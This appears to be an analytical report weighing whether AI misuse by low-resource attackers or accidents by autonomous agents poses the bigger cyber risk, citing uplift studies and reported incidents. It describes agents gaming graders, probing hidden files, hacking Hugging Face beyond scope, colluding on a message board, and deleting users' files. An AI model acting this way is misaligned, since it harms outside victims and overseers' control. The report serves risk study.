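# AI-Assisted Cyberattacks by Low-Resource Actors, and Whether Misuse or Accident Is the Bigger Concern

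## What the question is, and the terms it needs

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an attack on a computer system in which an AI model does some or all of the technical work. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that an inexperienced attacker used two AI coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to break into at least 14 companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to attack it.

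The two cases raise the questions of how much AI helps people with little money, staff or training attack computer systems, and whether that help is a bigger concern than AI systems doing such damage by accident. "Bigger" can mean more harm so far or worse harm in the future, and the answer may depend on which is meant. The answer matters because the remedies differ. For example, refusing requests for help with a break-in would not stop a model from escaping its own developer's test.

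### The stages of an intrusion

A break-in is a series of tasks, each of which used to need its own skill. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses a seven-stage scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. For crimes committed for money, five simpler stages are enough: finding a target, getting in, moving through the network, taking or locking data, and getting paid.

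An attacker finds a target by looking at what an organisation exposes to the internet, such as login pages, out-of-date software and staff names. Most of this information is public. Searching through it used to take patience and enough technical knowledge to recognise which details offered a way in.

Attackers usually break in by tricking a person or exploiting a software flaw. The trick is often phishing, which means sending a message that lures someone into opening a harmful file or giving up a password. Clumsy translation used to give many of these messages away, but by January 2024 AI could write them without such mistakes, according to *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A software flaw that weakens security is called a vulnerability, and the code or method that takes advantage of it is called an exploit.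 Many vulnerabilities are publicly known and already have a fix, so an attacker needs only a victim who hasn't installed it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. Finding one can take an expert months, which is why zero-days have mostly belonged to states and rich criminal groups.

The first machine an attacker reaches seldom holds anything valuable. The attacker then has to collect passwords, gain administrator privileges and reach other machines, preferably without setting off an alarm. Security specialists call this lateral movement. Experience mattered more here than in the earlier stages, because every network is different and a method that works in one may fail in another. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC expected AI to give less-skilled attackers a large gain in phishing over the following two years but no help with lateral movement.

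The attacker then does the damage by copying data out of the network, or by encrypting it so that the owner cannot use it and demanding money for the key. Software that does the latter is called ransomware. Someone has to work out which files matter and keep the encryption from failing halfway.

Getting paid takes different skills. The usual routes are extortion, selling the data or the access, tricking a firm into paying a false invoice, and stealing funds directly. Each requires buyers, negotiating skill or a way to launder the proceeds, and a good programmer may have none of these. An attacker who fails to get paid has still harmed the victim.

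The stages also differ greatly in the resources they take. Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate what it would take to repeat thirteen famous attacks if a Google security specialist of middling skill did the work without AI. Preparing the malicious code and tools took the largest share, about 36 per cent of the total on average, and Rodriguez and colleagues count it as a bottleneck (a stage that takes at least a tenth of the resources) in nine of the attacks. Reconnaissance, the search for a target and a way in, took about 19 per cent, and installing the software on the victim's machine took about 3 per cent. The estimates are rough because only one or two people made the initial estimate for each attack. The attacks were also exceptional. They include Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of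 2020. A small-time criminal would skip much of the work of preparing code and tools by using somebody else's code.

The unevenness still matters because an attacker has to get through every stage, so the hardest one limits the chance of success most. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each of four stages and a 10 per cent chance at the fifth, and the stages are independent. The chance of completing the whole attack is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7 per cent. An AI system that makes one of the easy stages certain barely changes that figure, while one that raises the hard stage from 10 to 50 per cent lifts it to about 33 per cent. To judge how much AI helps with hacking, we therefore need to know which stage it helps with and whether the attacker was stuck there.

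### Who counts as a low-resource attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, ranks attacks by the effort behind them and first published its ranking in 2024. The table follows the version in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), and the last column applies this report's definition.

| Level | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Low-resource? |
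|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | Yes |
| 2. Professional, opportunistic | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Yes, at the upper edge |
| 3. Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | No |
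| 4. Leading institution, standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | No |
| 5. Leading institution, top priority | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | A handful of the most capable states | No |

A low-resource actor is a person or small group with little money, staff or expertise, as opposed to a state agency or an established criminal organisation. Whether RAND's second level counts as low-resource is a judgement call, because a lone professional may lack money and staff but not skill. A disgruntled employee may have no budget, but RAND puts insiders at level three because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a syndicate. This report's definition excludes insiders because their advantage is access, which AI does not supply.

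The bottom of the first level consists of "script kiddies", the security industry's old, derogatory name for people who run attack tools that others wrote. They can still do harm. Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* quotes Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig, who names Lapsus$ and Killnet as successful examples. She describes their members as young or less knowledgeable, and their methods as tricking people and indiscriminately flooding websites with traffic. Both groups became known before capable AI agents existed. Morin contrasts them with FIN7, a highly skilled crime group with no known tie to a state, which would be at level three.

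RAND's levels measure what goes into an attack, which investigators used to be able to infer from the result, because a polished operation meant a well-staffed attacker. This inference has weakened. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker, several financially motivated individuals and a state spy, all of whom sustained campaigns against many victims. In the company's judgement, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The report concludes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Investigators therefore have to classify an attacker using evidence about the person, such as recovered logs or an arrest, which exists for only a fraction of attacks.

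### Uplift, and what to compare it with

Uplift is the gain that a person gets from AI. In its simplest form it is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = (chance of success with AI) − (chance of success without AI)

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports AI's effect in percentage points. In its trial, novices with AI completed the easiest of three simulated attacks 18 percentage points more often than novices without it. The trial's estimates for completed attacks were generally not statistically significant, so the figure here only illustrates the unit. A difference in points is less likely to mislead than a ratio. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, the chance has tripled, but the novice still fails 97 times in 100. NCSC's 2024 forecast of "significant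 uplift" in phishing for the least skilled attackers included the qualifier "from low base".

Most of the argument over uplift is about the baseline, or what an attacker could do without AI. That baseline has to include search engines, which find tutorials and descriptions of known flaws, and attack software that anyone can download or hire from criminals who run it as a service. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that script kiddies, who relied on such tools, could not exploit even a known vulnerability unless a better programmer had prepared the code, whereas an AI agent will now write and run that code on request. AI may therefore add little beyond convenience when a ready-made exploit is in circulation, but it may make an attack possible when there is none. A study that left the control group without the internet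 would credit AI with both kinds of attack, even though novices could already carry out the first.

The baseline also changes over time. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such experiments, and shifting baselines were among the problems they described. AI is now so widely used in everyday work that it is hard to define what a person "without AI" uses, or to keep a control group away from it. AI tools are also spreading in the criminal market. In a later assessment that looks ahead to 2027, NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would open intrusion to a wider range of state and non-state actors. The baseline should exclude such tools when the question is what AI as a whole has changed, but include them when a developer is deciding whether to release one more model, since attackers will have them either way.

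Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, uses it only for help to people who mean harm. Anthropic used it mainly when discussing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did not say how to measure it. OpenAI rarely used it, and then to describe one model's improvement over an earlier one rather than any change in human performance.

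Measuring uplift as a difference in the probability of success also leaves out how often a person tries. Rodriguez and colleagues separate "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Suppose a criminal attempts ten break-ins a month and succeeds in 2 per cent of them, or one every five months on average. If AI lets the same person attempt 500 a month at the same success rate, we would expect ten successes a month, even though the uplift per attempt is zero. In this report, uplift therefore covers speed and scale as well as success, always compared with what the same person could do using the tools available without AI.

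### Misuse, accidents and the systems involved

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes using an AI system. An accident is harm that an AI system causes without its developer or user intending it. The two can involve identical technical steps and differ only in intent. If a company tells a model to attack a practice target and the model attacks a stranger's server instead, that is an accident, even though the company asked for an attack.

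The division between accident and misuse entered AI policy through two papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes how badly designed systems could cause unintended harm, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) surveys deliberate harm, including cyberattacks. The two categories remain in use, though some researchers argue, including in GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, that they leave out important risks.

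Uplift measures only misuse. It compares a person with AI to the same person without it, and in an accident no person was trying to attack the victim. Misuse and accidents can therefore be compared only by the harm they do.

Accidents of this sort require a system that can act. An agent is an AI model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps with little human direction. Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* quotes Anthropic's description of models that "run in loops where they take autonomous actions". While a chatbot can tell a novice what to type, an agent types the command itself, reads the result and decides what to try next. This ability lets a criminal hand over the work, and it also lets an unsupervised model get into systems it should not access.

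One reason an agent may misbehave is reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI describes an early example from a boat-racing game, where the program kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race. An agent with hacking skills and an internet connection has more ways to cheat than a program confined to a game.

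A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Some models are closed, meaning that people can use them only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. Others are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and then run or alter the model beyond the developer's control. Cyber safeguards are the refusals, automatic filters and account bans that developers use to stop a model from helping with attacks. A downloaded model has no account to ban, whoever runs it can leave the filters off, and further training can wear away the refusals. Safeguards on closed models also have gaps. The politically motivated hacker in Anthropic's report used stolen access keys, and cutting off a stolen key also cuts off the customer it belongs to.

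Researchers measure hacking skill mostly with two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the person or model must break into a small isolated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof of success. A cyber range is a larger and more realistic simulated network, in which an attacker has to link several stages together. Both are safe and easy to score, but their targets have usually been passive, with no one to detect and block the intruder. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders.

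## The case that misuse by small groups is the bigger concern

After the accidents of July 2026, some specialists said that people were still the greater danger. Eadicicco's CNN article *AI isn't the biggest cybersecurity problem. People are* quotes Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence: "It's the humans that we need to watch out for." Adam Meyers, head of counter adversary operations at the security company CrowdStrike, argued that the accidents happened under special test conditions, and that someone using an ordinary chatbot won't break into the FBI by mistake. He also argued that people make the decisions, such as whether to spy on a rival or swindle a stranger.

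The test conditions were unusual. OpenAI had turned off restrictions on high-risk hacking, and Anthropic had run its tests without the safeguards in its public models. Britain's AI Security Institute had also disabled some tools that could have limited what its models did. This supports Meyers's point about ordinary chatbot users, but it is less reassuring about developers, who will keep testing models with the safeguards off to learn what they can do. His second reason is more about blame than the amount of harm, since a break-in doesn't hurt the victim more because a person decided on it.

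The argument that intent should lead to more harm rests on four premises. First, many people want to attack computer systems but few know how. Second, AI lets people without that skill carry out attacks. Third, nobody can recall a tool once it has spread. Fourth, attackers look for the weakest target and try again after failing, whereas accidents happen without anyone trying to cause harm.

### Motive without skill

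In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks this was partly bravado. But in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), he points out that causing that kind of damage took skill, and argues that skill usually comes with restraint. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know how to bring down bridges, but hardly any of them do, in his view because their long training also instils a moral code.

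In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar argument about biological weapons. He suggests that people with the ability to cause mass destruction may be less likely to have the motive, and vice versa. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" may have the motive but not the discipline to learn how, and AI could give that person the expert's ability.

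The correlation matters because it affects how much AI could increase the number of potential attackers. In a hypothetical population of a million, 1 per cent would attack if they could and 1 per cent have the skill. If the two traits are unrelated, 100 people have both. If skilled people are only a tenth as likely as everyone else to want to attack, about 10 do. If AI then made everyone able to attack, there would be about 10,000 potential attackers in either case, a hundredfold increase in the first and a thousandfold increase in the second.

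The correlation is probably weaker in hacking than in medicine. One reader of Schneier's blog offered a different explanation for the rarity of murderous doctors: medical students with dangerous impulses have to hide them for a decade from supervisors who tend to fail such students. Hacking has no such filter, because people can teach themselves and don't need a licence. Skilled criminal groups such as FIN7 show that many able hackers feel no professional restraint. AI can still add attackers, but the example's hundredfold case is a better guide than its thousandfold one. Both cases assume that AI gives everyone the necessary skill.

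There are good reasons to think the motive for ordinary cybercrime is common. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, lists extortion, political ideology and curiosity among hackers' motives, and adds that many more people must be willing to hack than to use a nuclear weapon because hacking does so much less damage. Vakaris Noreika of Nord Security told Communications of the ACM that cybercrime can look attractive where people have decent internet access but few legitimate jobs. He also warned that many people in poorer regions lack the access or basic digital literacy to use such tools. This evidence does not show how many people would attack if AI made it easy.

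The motive to do great harm is much rarer, and Amodei says the best objection to his own view is that people may not use the means available to them. He observes that mass murderers copy one another, with serial killings common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings later, though no change in technology explains the shift. A method that takes months may also demand more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei considers this "very flimsy protection", since motives can change and some terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, are very patient. Impatience should protect even less against hacking, because an AI agent does much of the tedious work.

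In at least one clear case, a lack of skill held back people who wanted to do great harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but failed with both, even though one of its senior figures, Seiichi Endo, had training in virology. The cult did obtain sarin, a nerve gas, and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but a contagious disease could have killed far more.

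Another reader of Schneier's blog objected that anyone who wants to kill can already find a way, which is true of killing a few people but not of killing many, as Aum Shinrikyo wanted to do. A stronger objection to Amodei is that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict his idea that able people rarely have the motive. He answers that if an attack takes high ability, the people who succeed will have it, even if most people with the motive don't. This is plausible but hard to check, because those who lacked the ability left no attacks to count. He expects the same logic to apply to cyberattacks, but his examples all involve physical violence, and he gives no case of a would-be saboteur who failed for lack of hacking skill.

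### Ability without skill

Schneier writes that skill and ability meant the same thing for most of history, until computers separated them. The number of potential attackers grew as script kiddies' tools spread. He thinks AI is widening the gap between skill and ability faster, because a model can break into a network and steal data with little detailed direction. He adds that all these systems work better when skilled people use them.

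*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) makes an economic version of this argument. An AI system is efficient if it does a task more quickly or cheaply than a person, which means more people can afford an attack. It is scalable if adding computing power or making copies lets it do the task many more times, so people who could already afford an attack can attack more often. When each attempt costs less, victims who were not worth the trouble before become worth attacking.

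Brundage and colleagues' main example was spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to one person. The attacker has to pick a valuable target, study the target's colleagues and friends, and write something believable. Tailored messages work better than generic ones but take skilled labour, so attackers had to choose between a few good attempts and many poor ones. Brundage and colleagues expected automation to ease this tradeoff, and suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak the victim's language.

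They also thought that AI could increase motive as well as ability. A person who expects to stay anonymous and never has to deal with the victim may be more willing to attack. They cited military drone operators, who often develop post-traumatic stress because they still have to watch their targets and pull the trigger. I expect this effect to be small for cybercrime, because attackers already had little contact with their victims before AI.

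The forecast applied only if defenders did not develop adequate defences. It also did not specify which attackers would gain most. Noreika says novices get the more noticeable advantage because they start from nothing. Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Communications of the ACM that attacks on industrial control systems need detailed knowledge of the particular site, which AI tools alone may not have but elite criminals can obtain. If skilled criminals gain as much as novices, misuse could still be the bigger concern, but small groups would not be the main reason. A later section covers controlled trials with novices, which test this question more directly.

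### From more attackers to more harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, turn the argument into a calculation. They estimate the harm from a type of attack by multiplying four quantities:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, a thousand attackers each make ten attempts in a year, and 2 per cent of the 10,000 attempts succeed. At $50,000 each, those 200 intrusions cause $10 million in losses. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 6 per cent, there are 1,200 intrusions and $60 million in losses. Losses grow sixfold because attempts double and the success rate triples, even though that rate rises by only four percentage points.

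The example holds the damage per intrusion constant, but new attackers might do less damage. If they mostly broke into small firms and caused $10,000 of damage each time, 1,200 intrusions would cost $12 million, barely more than before. An anonymous reader of Schneier's blog also objected that a defence that stops one script kiddie stops all of them, so it may not matter how many there are. In the formula, the chance of success stays the same however many people try, but a thousand people using the same tool against the same patched server will all fail. The reader added that if one attacker can get in, they all can.

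Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing messages to states conducting espionage. In seven, they estimated a higher expected loss with the AI of late 2025 than without it. No single one of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones. Only three scenarios involved attackers at RAND's first two levels.

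These results are weaker support than they look. Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so its helping in most of them is not surprising. They also assumed that attackers could use all of a model's dangerous capabilities, with no safeguards. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms by a criminal syndicate. For the rest, Murray and colleagues used an AI model to simulate five experts. Where they could compare the two, the human experts' estimates of the increase in loss were sometimes more than ten times the AI model's. Murray and colleagues call their figures illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

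### Tools that nobody can recall

A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after discovering that it has made break-ins easy. Schneier expects people to share copies without guardrails, as script kiddies shared hacking tools, so he thinks having companies report malicious requests to the authorities would gain "a few months at best". The best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading closed ones, so Schneier overstates the case when he says that small open models, especially several working together, are just as good. But that gap only delays attackers' access to the tools.

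Schneier also rejects the idea of training models without any information about attacks. Doctors can't learn to treat poisoning without learning how poisons work, and people can use a model that finds flaws to exploit them as well as fix them.

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. He gives the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction and wanted his colleagues to keep their research secret. To persuade them, Szilard had to explain the danger, which spread the idea further.

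A hacking tool can't be recalled once it is released, but the harm it does also depends on how many targets still lack the fix. Bostrom acknowledges that a vulnerability can close if an affordable protection becomes available. Schneier hopes defenders will use AI to find and repair flaws first, and one of his readers said that his team had just spent six months doing so. A released tool is therefore most dangerous to people who don't install fixes.

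### An attacker who chooses and adapts

A criminal needs to beat only the weakest defence. Suppose ten firms in a thousand have left a known flaw open. An attacker who checks all thousand will find all ten, while a runaway agent that strays into one firm at random has a 1 per cent chance of landing on one of them. AI reduces the effort of checking, and Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to use it to rank victims by wealth and willingness to pay. They also expected automated tools to respond to the defender's actions, so blocking one way in may just send the attacker to another.

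Accidents can adapt too, because an agent working towards a goal can search for openings and try again after a failure. The models that broke into Hugging Face did not get in by chance. But a developer whose agent attacks a stranger wants the attack to stop, and can shut the agent down and change the test, while a criminal wants the attack to continue, hides it from the victim and spends the proceeds on the next one. This difference is a better reason to worry about misuse than the claim that accidents don't adapt, although it assumes that the developer notices the accident.

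### How much a small group could destroy

The argument so far has concerned many attacks of moderate size, but Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns the worst case. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

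Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. States today cannot reliably stop every individual from acting, and among billions of people a few would destroy a city even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls this group "the apocalyptic residual". If one person in a million belongs to it, a thousand people with bombs will probably include none of them, but a hundred million will include about a hundred, each able to act alone.

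Bostrom's threshold depends on both how easy it is to cause harm and how much harm results. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, even though the germ was only moderately easy to make. A technology that causes moderate harm could also be ruinous if it were extremely easy to use.

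Hacking by small groups seems closer to the second kind, and it falls far short of the threshold. Halving world output would mean losing tens of trillions of dollars a year, while the loss in the invented example is $60 million. Murray and colleagues excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic, but they were considering the models of 2025. Amodei gives cyberattacks less attention than biological ones because they are much less likely to kill people and because defenders have some hope of keeping up. He also worries substantially more about large organisations using AI to seize power than about small groups using it to destroy.

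Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving the world towards "easy nukes" and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

The hypothesis also doesn't rank misuse above accidents. Bostrom includes a category for technologies that could devastate civilisation without anyone meaning harm. As a small-scale illustration, he describes an American nuclear test in 1954 that was more than twice as powerful as planned because scientists had misjudged how one ingredient would react. Schneier, whose July essay supplies much of the argument about skill, doesn't rank misuse first either. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), adapted from a talk he gave that August, he judges it worse for an AI to hack a system inadvertently than on someone's instructions, "because we might never know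 it happened".

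## The case that accidents by autonomous systems are the bigger concern

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more cases of its agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover them until months later. Such accidents may stay unknown unless the developer looks for them, whereas an extortionist has to tell the victim about a break-in to get paid.

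People who consider accidents the bigger concern argue that the usual defences against crime do little to prevent them. They also argue that accidents result from how developers train their models, so the danger would remain even if no criminal could use a model.

### Nobody to deter

The threat of prison deters some would-be hackers, and police can arrest some of the others. Neither works on a model, and hacking law may not apply to the company that ran it. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, said the law depends on whether someone "knowingly" hacked a site, and that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

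In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) suggest holding users responsible only for the plain intent of their instructions. If an AI system violates the reasonable meaning of a request, they count that as the system's misbehaviour. One reader of their essay objected that a construction company can't excuse a collapsed bridge by saying it never meant the bridge to fall.

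Lawsuits and fines can deter a company from running careless tests, even though they can't deter a model. Deterrence also fails against criminals who don't expect to get caught. The law can address accidents, though it may need to punish carelessness as well as intent.

### How training can teach a model to overstep

The proposed mechanism is reward hacking. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program called a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts.

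Training can reward cheating when the grader checks only the result. If the grader checks whether software passes its tests, an agent that rewrites the tests can score as well as one that repairs the software. Suppose an honest method succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts and a cheat succeeds in 5 per cent. If the agent tries both equally often, five of every six high scores come from cheating, and training strengthens the cheat more than the honest method. If the task has no honest solution, all the high scores come from cheating.

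The model may then learn a general habit as well as the particular trick. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July break-in. During the run, the model increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of its tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to repeat it in its hacking tests.

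The agents rarely gave up, which made matters worse, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Their hacking skill let them look for a shortcut on other companies' servers, whereas a model without that skill would have been stuck.

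Days of hacking did not improve the agents' scores, because most already had the correct answer through cheating and OpenAI's grader did not check how they had obtained it. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that it would. Training had apparently given them a habit of chasing reward that persisted when there was no more reward to get.

OpenAI says a main cause was agents trying to look up solutions online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. Two of the three investigators work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Both accounts describe reward hacking, but hiding the answers would not have removed the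 motive that Wijk and colleagues found.

OpenAI lists unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals as separate causes alongside reward hacking. One agent hesitated to attack a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to.

### Wishes granted too literally

In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), Schneier attributes the same behaviour to the limits of language. He compares AI agents to the genies of folklore, which grant wishes in ways the wisher regrets. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, so his food and his daughter turned to gold too. Midas couldn't list every exception in advance, and Schneier argues that people instructing an agent can't either. A developer can forbid stealing the test answers after an agent has done it once, but an agent can still find another unintended way to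 satisfy the request.

Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two ways this can go wrong. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, takes the words literally and delivers the wrong thing, such as a coffee plantation when someone asked for coffee. A "golem" genie delivers the right thing but harms others to do so, as when an agent books a flight by hacking the airline. They propose a "genie coefficient" for the gap between what a user asked for and what the system did. Testers would measure it by putting tempting shortcuts in a walled-off copy of a real system and weighting each failure by the harm it would cause.

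The comparison fits some incidents better than others. Britain's AI Security Institute published the instructions it had given to agents that acted against real people and organisations during a test. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier judged from those instructions that the models had found loopholes and not broken any rules. A reader of his blog noted that the institute had instructed the agents not to give up, and that a configuration mistake had sometimes made the task seem impossible.

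The Hugging Face break-in is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Schneier writes that the model did not understand the difference between solving the problem and stealing a solution, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway. Clearer instructions can help a model that has misread a request, but they are less likely to stop one that recognises an action is out of scope and takes it anyway.

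### The strongest models run in the laboratory first

A developer has to run a model before releasing it, so keeping a dangerous model from the public does not prevent this kind of accident. The July break-in mainly involved a research model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards and never intended to release.

OpenAI had also not used its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. The lack of monitoring is therefore hard to excuse, but it also means that a fairly simple precaution might have prevented the worst of the damage.

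The danger won't stay in the laboratories. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### Counting the expected loss

The expected loss from misuse depends on how many people attack. The equivalent for accidents has no attackers in it:

expected yearly loss = agent runs × chance of a harmful departure × damage per departure

A run is one agent working on one task, and it fails if the agent does damage that nobody intended. Suppose people start ten million runs in a year, one in a million fails, and each failure costs $200,000. The ten failures cost $2 million in total. If a better model is half as likely to fail, but people use it ten times as often and trust it with systems where a failure costs twice as much, there are 50 failures and the total rises to $20 million.

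The danger from accidents can grow with capability even if no criminal gets access, because people give a better agent more work and more permissions. Failures could become more or less likely, since better training might reduce cheating, but a more skilled agent can take harmful shortcuts that a weaker one couldn't.

The number of runs is already large. OpenAI's monitoring system reviews tens of millions of runs by the company's coding agents, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. The chance of a harmful departure is much harder to estimate. In the AI Security Institute's test, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. But the test was a single hacking challenge, and one model took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Applying that rate to ordinary coding work would give an implausibly high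 number of accidents.

The formula also leaves out how failures are distributed. If a thousand agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing independently, there will be one failure on average and almost never more than five. If they share a fault that makes them all fail in the same rare situation, the average is still one, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all thousand fail at once. Copies of a model share the same parameters, so they are more likely to fail together than a thousand different people are to all commit crimes on the same day.

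Joint failures can also do more damage per agent. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. By pooling their work, the agents achieved things they probably could not have done alone.

The 90 per cent figure overstates how uniform the models were, because it covers only agents that were already using the board. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 700 took part in the attack, a few per cent at most, and some refused. Agents on the board also influenced one another, so a shared fault can't explain all of the agreement.

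### Whether the test conditions explain it

The main objection, which Meyers raised, is that the break-ins happened under special test conditions. OpenAI's own follow-up supports him. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and production harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what it may do.

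One reply is that the fault lies in the model and the safeguards only restrain it. The hundredfold drop is consistent with this, since the same model behaved badly again when the protections were missing. But Schneier and Raghavan treat genie behaviour as a property of the model and harness together. This seems closer to the truth, because people use the whole system and the harm depends on its failure rate. Even a hundredfold improvement is not enough to dismiss the problem. If customers started a thousand times as many runs as the laboratory, on tasks as tempting as the test, they would see ten times as many failures.

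Agents also misbehave in ordinary work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that made unintended changes to a user's computer and left it unusable. More recently, an investor reported that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his home folder during a cleanup (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1671*). A software engineer said the same model had deleted his entire production database. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, OpenAI called such deletions rare "honest mistakes" and said they were more likely when users gave the agent full access.

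These deletions were accidents in ordinary use, but they are poor evidence about break-ins. An agent that misreads a folder name has made a mistake rather than hacked its reward, and the victims had given the agents access to their own machines. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) mentions a closer parallel, an agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings. That agent harmed strangers to complete its task, though on a tiny scale.

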